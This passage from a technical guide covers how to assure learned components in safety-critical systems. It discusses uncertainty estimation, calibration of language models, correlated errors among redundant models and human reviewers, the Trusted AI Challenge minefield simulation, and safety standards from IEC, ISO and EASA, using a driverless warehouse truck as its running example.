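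In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested a wrapper that estimates a classifier's uncertainty. They used series of German traffic sign pictures to which they had added rain, dirt and other defects. The classifier was wrong on 7.9 percent of single pictures. A majority vote over the pictures so far in a series reduced this to 5.6 percent on average, and to 3.7 percent by the tenth picture. For 65.9 percent of cases, the wrapper estimated an error rate of at most 0.72 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. When the researchers instead multiplied the uncertainties of successive pictures as if errors were independent, the estimates were highly overconfident.

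This experiment left out the scope model because all the pictures came from within the intended scope. Its results therefore support how the wrapper handles known defects such as rain, but provide no evidence about unfamiliar surroundings. Someone also has to choose which conditions a wrapper measures. If nobody thought of clothing, the wrapper would give the same estimate in summer and winter.

### Unfamiliar inputs

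Distribution shift can break the guarantees of both wrappers and conformal prediction. Suppose the person is kneeling in 2 percent of cases, and the truck's prediction sets are wrong in all of those and in 8.2 percent of the rest, or about 10 percent overall. If kneeling rises to 6 percent of cases during a stocktake, coverage falls from 90 to about 86 percent. It could fall much further if people's winter coats resemble the plastic strips. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends the guarantee to some non-exchangeable data by subtracting a loss term from the guaranteed coverage, but engineers can use this result only if they can bound that term.

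Other methods estimate how accurate a model will be after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for all complex real-world shifts.

Engineers may want a system to detect unfamiliar inputs so that something other than the component can handle them. Many detectors look for low confidence, or for internal features far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither shows whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, because its confidence concerns only the choice between the two. It may also give low confidence for a familiar kind of picture that contains both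 animals.

They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures. On average, methods based on confidence also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. Common remedies didn't solve the problem:

- Combining several models can reveal where they disagree, but disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, including on unfamiliar inputs.
- Training a model to be unsure about unusual pictures helped with many new classes of object, but reduced accuracy by over 10 percent on familiar objects in altered pictures.
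- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the training examples resembled what the model later met.
- Larger models did better, but even the largest had features that couldn't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures.

These results come mostly from benchmarks with new classes of object, so they don't give a miss rate for the truck. The engineers would also prefer a classifier that recognises people in winter coats to one that flags them as unusual. Training the classifier to be unsure about unusual pictures could make these people harder to recognise.

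### How well language models judge themselves

Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, and recent studies find that it is often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now old. On average, they stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34 percent confidence but were right less than 10 percent of the time. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for a hand-over rule based on stated confidence, because hard cases are the most important ones to hand over. Models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated on the age questions.

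Newer models vary widely in how well they estimate their own uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four answers and always states 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, while five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, had the worst score, 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

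A model with badly calibrated confidence may still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 valid problems, it predicted a success rate of 62 percent but achieved 10 percent. Part of this gap probably arises because the model chose the problems itself, which favours those whose difficulty it underestimated. But it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher and only 5 of the other 70, so its ratings would have helped someone decide which to try first.

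On a new task, a component's confidence may not even rank its answers usefully. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify an answer by its author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher when they were wrong. This was one narrow task, but a team can't tell in advance whether its own task will resemble it.

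An agent's confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether it will complete the whole job. An agent that is right on 95 percent of steps could complete as few as 50 percent of ten-step jobs if its errors are spread across jobs, or as many as 95 percent if they are concentrated in a few. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on jobs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a job.

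Recalibration can help if engineers have results from the same kind of task. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), three small commercial models gave overly narrow ranges for numerical estimates. Conformal prediction brought the share of ranges containing the true value close to the target.

### What to let the estimate decide

An imperfect estimate is good enough when errors cost little and people can discover them. The help-desk model's refunds are capped at £50, so if a human check costs £2, the hand-over rule lets the model act when its estimated error probability is below 0.04. If the model acts on 200 requests a day and is actually wrong on 10 percent of them, the company loses up to £1,000 a day, compared with £400 for checking them all. Checking 20 of these confident cases at random each day would give the company an 88 percent chance of finding an error on the first day. Without random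 checks, the company would review only the cases the model was unsure about and miss its confident mistakes.

Engineers can safely use low confidence to make the truck more cautious, for instance by having it slow down when the person detector is unsure. High confidence should not cancel a stop that the scanner has triggered. An overconfident detector would then make the truck slow down too rarely, but the scanner would still stop the truck for anything it detected.

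The curtain has no such protection, because the truck pushes through whenever the classifier is confident enough. The classifier could confidently mistake a coat that looks like plastic strips for the curtain, and the truck could injure the person wearing it. Neither calibration nor a detector for unfamiliar inputs would reliably catch this error. The engineers would do better to replace the curtain with an automatic door. The truck could then wait until the door was open and the scanner detected no obstacle, so safety at the doorway would no longer depend on the classifier telling plastic from a coat.

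## Will a second model or a human reviewer catch the errors?

If a component can't reliably tell when it is wrong, something else has to find its mistakes. A simple scanner can do this for the truck when distance alone reveals the danger. In other cases, engineers often add a second learned model or ask a person to check. The checker helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the component.

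### Two detectors on one truck

Suppose the engineers add a second person detector, and the truck stops if either one reports a person. Each detector fails in a share *p* of encounters. Correlated errors are errors that two parts make on the same cases more often than independence would predict. The correlation *r* measures this, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for detectors that always fail together. The chance that both fail in the same encounter is

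*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If two detectors each fail with probability *p* = 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.0001 of encounters. If their failures have a correlation of *r* = 0.3, both fail in 0.00307 of encounters, about 30 times as often. Over a year of 20,000 encounters, there would be 200 collisions with one detector, 2 with two independent detectors, and 61 with two detectors correlated to this degree.

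Dividing the formula by *p* gives the chance that the second detector fails when the first one has failed, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Here it is about 0.31, so the second detector catches 69 percent of the first one's failures instead of 99 percent. Halving both detectors' failure rates would reduce collisions from 61 to 30, whereas with independent detectors it would reduce them to a quarter. Reducing *r* from 0.3 to 0.1 instead would leave 22 collisions.

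The engineers can measure this by running the second detector on encounters where the first one failed. Out of 100 such encounters, the second should fail in about one if the failures are independent and in about 31 if *r* = 0.3, so a strong correlation shows up quickly. Ruling out a weak one takes longer. Even if the second detector succeeds in all 100, the 3/*n* rule only supports the claim that it misses less than 3 percent of what the first one misses, and collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 encounters. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

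### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before they used learned components. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Failure rates should be very low if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more cases and compared their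 output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Roughly half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one version, and versions from both universities shared them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The researchers suspected that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and they did not blame the specification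 for the shared faults.

Their counts also show that a second version was worth having. The average version failed in about 700 tests per million, and two versions picked at random both failed in about 13, so the second would have been correct in 98 percent of the cases where the first failed. If failures had been independent, both would have failed in only 0.4 tests per million. The *r* in the formula above is only about 0.02 here, but when failures are rare, even a slight correlation produces far more joint failures than independence would.

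A disagreement between two versions does not show which one is right, but this does not matter if the system can switch to a safe state. The Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper is cautious. It covers one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and concludes that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they never work.

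AI agents now make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and a team that wants to use them can run the same test for shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) follows the original procedure closely, with 200 random acceptance cases, a shared run of a million tests and the same statistics. Inspecting the code can't replace this test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier research measured whether such programs were correct and how different they looked, neither of which shows whether they fail on the same inputs.

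### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models learn from overlapping data, which is good reason to expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

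These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of *r*. They matter most for voting, since a wrong answer can win only if several models choose it. A detector that reports "person" or "clear" can miss someone only by reporting "clear", so for the truck the engineers need to know how often both detectors miss the same person.

Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right on 80 percent of questions and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on 99.6 percent. In the test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent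 of questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have known which one without the answer key.

Shared errors also affect forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a crowd. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But this is also true of people, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All three models are now old.

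Newer models may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This also undermines the common practice of having one model grade another, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In the same study, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A team that measures its help-desk model's error rate with a model grader should have people check a sample of the grades.

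### Which differences help

Using a second model from another supplier helps a little. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed in their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic design about 8 points more often. Most of the agreement remained even when models shared neither company nor design. Models from different suppliers can also be more alike than their names suggest. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

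Comparing how models behave may be better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To detect shared patterns in the text, they measured how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers together, and corrected for similarities that came only from using the same characters. They then checked how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

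On Tieman and Markou's scale, where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the average score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed almost no trend. The link between text patterns and shared failure held on all ten benchmarks after they allowed for accuracy and meaning, but it was modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicts. They did not test whether choosing models this way makes a system safer. Their measure could help a team draw up a shortlist, but the team should then count shared failures on its own task.

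For the truck, a different kind of sensor will probably help more than a different model. Suppose the first detector fails in 100 out of 10,000 encounters, 60 times because of low sun and 40 times because a pallet hides part of the person. A second model on the same camera might fail in half of each group, or 50 of the 100. A thermal camera doesn't depend on visible light, so it might fail in none of the low-sun cases and half of the pallet cases, or 20 of the 100. If each detector fails in 1 percent of encounters overall, *r* is about 0.49 for the two models and 0.19 for the ordinary and thermal cameras. The thermal camera would also have failures of its own, such as missing people whose padded coats keep their heat in, but the ordinary camera might detect some of them.

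Knight and Leveson recommended something similar. Hardware designers look for causes that could make all the redundant parts fail at once and change the designs to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different.

### What happens when a person checks

A human reviewer seems likely to make different mistakes from a model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses differences in standard deviations to make scores from different tasks comparable.

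| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but the combination was usually worse than using whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

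In more than 95 percent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average was +0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance. The experiments also measured average performance, which is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches rare, dangerous mistakes.

A later analysis of the same 74 papers, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat more encouraging. Only ten of the papers included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case. Typically, people did about 30 cases in one session without feedback. With feedback, people and AI together averaged 0.12 above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below without it. Explanations seemed to help only people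 who also got feedback (+0.30, compared with −0.31 without it). No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, and the true effects behind the positive averages could be zero, so the benefit of feedback is promising but not established.

Feedback is easier to arrange in some jobs than others. A worker who walks over to check behind a plastic curtain finds out at once whether someone is there, but one who approves pictures on a screen may never learn whether the decisions were right, so the engineers would have to send back the results.

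### Over-reliance, fatigue and time

People often accept an AI's answer without checking it. This over-reliance produces correlated errors because the reviewer repeats the AI's mistakes. Suppose the truck's curtain classifier sends its answer and a picture to a worker who, working alone, would miss 10 percent of the people in such pictures. If the worker accepts the answer "curtain" without looking at the picture half the time, the worker will miss 55 percent of the people the classifier mistook for a curtain. In an experiment mentioned in INCOSE's magazine, people in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot guide and ignored clearly marked exits.

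One remedy is to have the worker judge the picture before seeing the classifier's answer. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well known to beat either one alone. This approach takes more of the worker's time because the worker has to judge every picture.

People also become less vigilant over a shift, whether they are overworked or bored. Rare errors make this worse. If a worker checks 400 pictures a day and the classifier mislabels one in 1,000, the worker sees a mistake about once every two and a half days. The engineers could mix in pictures whose answers they know, perhaps ten a day. This would keep mistakes from becoming a surprise, give the worker feedback and show how many errors the worker misses.

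Even an attentive reviewer can't prevent a collision without enough time to react. If a worker watching the truck's camera needs two seconds to notice a person and press a button, the truck travels 4 metres before braking and another 2.6 metres before stopping. That total of 6.6 metres is too far to save someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. In the Tempe crash, the alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. A human check makes sense at the curtain only because the truck can stand still while it waits for an answer.

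### The Trusted AI Challenge

Engineers often have to use a component that they can't improve. A US university research network and an Army weapons centre posed this problem in a competition called the Trusted AI Challenge. Over three semesters, six university teams designed systems to guide troops across a simulated minefield. Drones surveyed the area, an AI estimator and a human expert judged where the mines were, and ground vehicles cleared a path. The teams could not alter or retrain the detectors, whose training conditions didn't fully match the simulated ground. They could only change how the system combined the reports, who decided what, and how the vehicles acted.

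In the first phase, the teams used a grid of 100 cells showing the AI's accuracy at each location, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. The average is 0.82, but few cells are near it. In 58 cells the accuracy is at least 0.94, and in 19 it is 0.56 or 0.57, little better than tossing a coin. Suppose a vehicle crosses the grid in a straight line and needs ten correct reports. If errors are independent, it gets them 65 percent of the time in the rightmost column and less than 1 percent of the time in the sixth. The choice of route therefore greatly changed the risk, even with the same detector. Later phases replaced the grid with a working simulation, then added more sensors and made mistakes deadly.

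A Purdue University team used a multi-armed bandit to learn when its system should rely on a human expert and when on an AI. This method keeps trying several options and gradually shifts towards those that have worked best. The system came to choose the human expert more often on rocky and swampy ground, and the AI more often on sandy and wooded ground.

The University of Virginia, one of the top teams, trained a program by trial and error to steer the vehicles, rewarding it for making progress, scanning and avoiding hazards. Because such a program outputs choices without reasons, the team added two measures that an operator could follow: the share of a ground vehicle's moves into cells where the detector's accuracy was below 50 percent, and the average predicted accuracy of the scanned cells around the vehicle. The 50 percent limit is lenient. No cell in the opening grid falls below it,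 so a vehicle could cross the worst part of that grid and still get a perfect score on the first measure.

In *Trusted AI SE*, a University of Arizona presentation, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues advise engineers to separate prediction from action and to have the part that decides account for uncertainty. Given the same report of "probably clear", the soldiers could wait until the whole path was clear, walk beside the vehicle, or follow some distance behind it. A system that turns the prediction directly into "go" hides these options. The team simulated each combination of mission plan and system design 100 times to compare them.

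The truck already has a separate brake controller, so its engineers could lower the braking threshold near the loading bay without retraining the detector. Seven judges scored the teams on twelve criteria, such as risk management and how well others could reuse their methods. The ranking therefore doesn't show which design would have kept the most soldiers alive.

### Twenty-one ways to divide the work

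Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University used the challenge's simulation to compare ways of pairing people with AI, and published the results in the same issue of INCOSE's magazine. In the simulation, a vehicle crosses a network of roads, and Singh and Szajnfarber tested seven ways of judging whether the road ahead is mined.

| Arrangement | How it judges a road |
|---|---|
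| Human only | A person decides. |
| AI only | The AI decides. |
| Human-AI team | A person decides on grassy and rocky ground, and the AI on swampy, sandy and wooded ground. |
| Human approver | The AI answers. If its confidence is too low for the person, the person judges the road instead. |
| AI-along-the-loop | A person answers and asks the AI when unsure. If they disagree, the more confident answer counts. |
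| Human-along-the-loop | The AI answers and asks a person when unsure. If they disagree, the more confident answer counts. |
| AI-on-the-loop | Both answer. If they disagree, the person's answer counts unless the AI is clearly more confident. |

They combined each of these with three ways to choose a detour, making 21 arrangements. The system could take the road with the shortest expected time, a person could choose from a list ranked by safety and progress, or the system could become more cautious after hitting a mine and bolder when running late.

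They varied the scale by using maps from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 junctions, with mines on a quarter of the roads, and by making people tire. They varied the environment by replacing mixed ground with maps of a single terrain. They ran each setting 5,000 times.

On small maps, the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines. As maps grew, human only and human approver hit more, AI only stayed steady, and the human-AI team still did fairly well. The ranking was different when the terrain changed. Human only and AI-along-the-loop varied least, while human approver and human-along-the-loop varied most. The human-AI team lost its advantage because, with only one kind of ground, there was nothing to divide between the human and the AI. No arrangement was best in all conditions, and those that varied least across terrains were not always the fastest or safest.

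The assumptions behind the simulation explain part of this. At the midpoints of the accuracy ranges that Singh and Szajnfarber assumed, a rested person is more accurate than the AI on every terrain except sand. The person's midpoint drops by a quarter of a percentage point with each decision, so the AI becomes more accurate after about 10 decisions on swampy ground, 20 on wooded, 40 on grassy and 50 on rocky. Giving swampy and wooded ground to the AI is therefore a good rule only for long missions.

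Nobody measured that rate of tiring on real operators, so the decline of the human-only arrangement on large maps largely follows from the researchers' assumption. The more informative result is that the same tiredness did much less harm in some arrangements than in others. The simulation also assumes that people's and the AI's confidence exactly matches their accuracy, which is often untrue of real models. Hitting a mine in the simulation wastes an hour of work but destroys no vehicle and kills nobody. An engineer shouldn't copy the ranking, but could repeat the simulation with accuracy figures and reviewer data from the actual system.

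The simulated person is also always available, which is hard to guarantee when many machines share a few helpers. Waymo has fewer remote staff than cars, which normally works because few cars need help at once. But power cuts in San Francisco stalled many of them at the same time. If the warehouse had 20 trucks and one worker to answer their calls, a lighting failure could make all 20 call together. At a minute per call, the last truck would wait 20 minutes, and the worker would be under pressure to approve each picture after a glance.

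## How does the role given to the AI change the proof required?

How much evidence engineers need about a component depends on what its failure could cause and what else would prevent the harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) recommends to other regulators that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. For example, a software tool may need no approval of its own if engineers independently check all of its output. A model that moves from giving advice to controlling a machine therefore needs new evidence, even if its parameters haven't changed.

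### One detector in three roles

Suppose the warehouse accepts at most one collision with an unnoticed person per 100,000 encounters. At 20,000 encounters a year, that is at most one collision every five years on average.

In the first role, the truck has a driver, and the detector only sounds a buzzer. Without the buzzer, the driver overlooks someone in 1 encounter in 10,000. The detector may miss one in ten of these people, provided the driver always brakes in time when the buzzer sounds. In the second role, the detector brakes a driverless truck, and a laser scanner stops the truck in 99 of every 100 encounters where the detector has failed. The detector may then fail in 1 encounter in 1,000. In the third role, there is no scanner, so the detector has to meet the target on its own.

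| Role of the detector | Highest acceptable failure rate | Encounters without a failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a driver | 1 in 10 of the people the driver overlooks | 29 |
| Brakes, with an independent backup | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Brakes alone | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

At 100 staged encounters a day, these trials would take a morning, a month and eight years respectively. If the truck moved too slowly to do more than bruise someone, the warehouse might accept one collision a year, which would make each acceptable failure rate five times as high.

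The 29 encounters are enough only if they resemble the ones drivers overlook, which are probably hard for a camera too. Drivers may also start to rely on the buzzer and overlook more people. If the driver now overlooks someone in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the detector catches 90 percent of these people, the truck hits someone in 1 encounter in 10,000, as often as it did without the buzzer. The engineers therefore have to observe drivers with the buzzer switched on before they can call the detector's role advisory.

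### Industrial machines

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level lowers that limit by a factor of ten. If the truck runs for 4,800 hours a year, it has about four encounters an hour. The warehouse's target would then allow about 4 failures in 100,000 hours, which is too many even for SIL 1.

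The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has almost nothing on learned components. Its table of software design techniques includes AI for fault correction, which means using AI to repair faults while a program runs, and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only that technique, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety functions. The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle. The committee wrote it for software that programmers design, so a team with a neural network has no clear way to meet many of its requirements.

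ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, offers a way to sort the cases. It divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II those standards are not enough, but known methods can make up the difference. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. The report also grades how an AI component is used:

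| Level | Place of the AI | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can decide what the safety function does | The detector alone triggers the brakes. |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make that decision | A network looks for signs of wear in the scanner. |
| B1 and B2 | Only in the development of the safety system | A language model helps to write the monitor's code. |
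| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The detector slows the truck early, which changes how often the scanner has to stop it. |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separate enough to have no effect on it | A camera counts pallets. |

The detector thus moves from A1 to C if the scanner takes over the whole safety function.

A third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes. The draft scope of its first part, on the website for BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, includes class I software. It includes class II only in combination with TS 22440, a specification that will succeed TR 5469, and leaves out class III. The draft scope of the part on software lists all three classes, but the wording BSI has published is so garbled that it is unclear how classes II and III are treated. Their treatment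 matters for the truck, because a deep network that detects people is unlikely to be in class I.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition of IEC 61508, and IEC's vote on the second part is due to close on 13 November 2026. TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains worked examples, and the comment period for a committee draft ended in April 2026. For now, engineers have a standard from 2010 and a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements.

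### Road vehicles

The car safety standard ISO 26262 takes a function's role into account. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm. If a detector only warns the driver, an attentive driver can still brake when it misses something. If the same detector controls a car with nobody at the wheel, the rating for avoiding harm gets worse and the required integrity level can rise.

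ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a detector can miss a person in a padded coat while working exactly as built. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Engineers following it look for situations in which a correctly working function is dangerous, and reduce the risk from both the known situations and those nobody has thought of yet. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects the two standards when the component uses AI. It covers safety requirements for the model and its data, and the argument that the result is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard.

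### Authority and severity in European aviation

Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA plans at first to limit supervised learning in aircraft equipment, in which a model learns from labelled examples, to level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, to level D. It plans these limits because it has little operating experience with its guidance and because there are no ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives.

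EASA also grades AI by authority. Level 1 AI helps a person, who makes the decisions and carries out every action. Level 2 AI can choose and perform actions while a person oversees and can override it. Level 3 AI has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with no supervision (3B). In the September 2026 paper, EASA also lists a Level 0 for processing information with no link to a decision.

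By this scale, the buzzer is Level 1, automatic braking with a driver on board is Level 2, and the driverless truck is Level 3B. Adding the scanner would reduce the harm that a detector failure can cause, but the truck would stay at 3B because no person would have any more control. Engineers therefore have to consider severity as well as the AI level when they decide how much proof a component needs.

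For the component itself, EASA asks for learning assurance. This is the planned work by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. EASA arranges the work in a W shape, which adds training and its verification to the V-shaped process that engineers use for ordinary systems. For the truck, the main steps would be as follows:

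1. Write the detector's requirements and define the conditions in which it must work.
2. Collect and label pictures, show that they represent those conditions, and keep the training and test sets apart.
3. Choose a type of model and a training method, and train the detector.
4. Verify its accuracy on new pictures and its stability when pictures change slightly.
5. Install it on the truck's computer and check that it still behaves as it did after training.
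6. Test it against the requirements from step 1, and have independent people review the data and the training.

The second step may be the hardest. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking each one. If the truck's engineers split six conditions, such as light and distance, into five ranges each, they get 15,625 boxes, and testing each box once at 100 staged encounters a day would take five months. With ten conditions, they get almost 9.8 million boxes, and the same testing would take 267 years.

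The number of boxes also depends on which conditions the engineers choose, and EASA gives them little help with this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tables for defining the domain. When applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the tables produced a more detailed definition than earlier ones for the same use, but they cannot include conditions that nobody has thought of.

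### From guidance to rules

EASA's AI guidance is not yet a general rule, but EASA can apply it to a single product through a special condition. EASA reported in its May 2023 AI roadmap that it was already doing this with its first two concept papers.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems in any part of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period ended in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each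 domain, such as air traffic control.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work would go too far, and that systems whose decision-making nobody can follow are unsuitable for such work. Applied strictly, the second demand would exclude most deep networks, even those that only warn an attentive pilot. EASA instead accepts that developers may not be able to open the "black box" fully, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. This is more workable, but safety then depends heavily on those other means.

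EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft added Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. Draft guidance for an aircraft that acts with nobody supervising, the counterpart of the driverless truck, has therefore existed for only a few months.

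### The United States and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far published mainly principles rather than detailed objectives. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours using existing certification rules and industry standards, and introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes models that stop learning before release from those that continue, and warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the system.

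ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe, is the standard most likely to serve both regulators. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing it together. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. In aircraft, developers can't use the standard if the hazard analysis calls for a level higher than C.

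The first ballot on the draft standard produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft on 2 October, with a new target of 31 December. EUROCAE's *WG 114* schedules a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. The draft also differs from Issue 02 on air traffic systems. It covers software assurance levels up to level 2, the second most demanding, which EASA's initial limit excludes. Developers of a level 2 system could follow the new standard and still not have an application that EASA would accept.

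### What a good process can establish

One reason to examine the learning process is that, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out, no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large range of inputs. Mathematical proof is one alternative to testing. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but those networks took a handful of numbers as input, whereas the truck's detector takes a whole picture.

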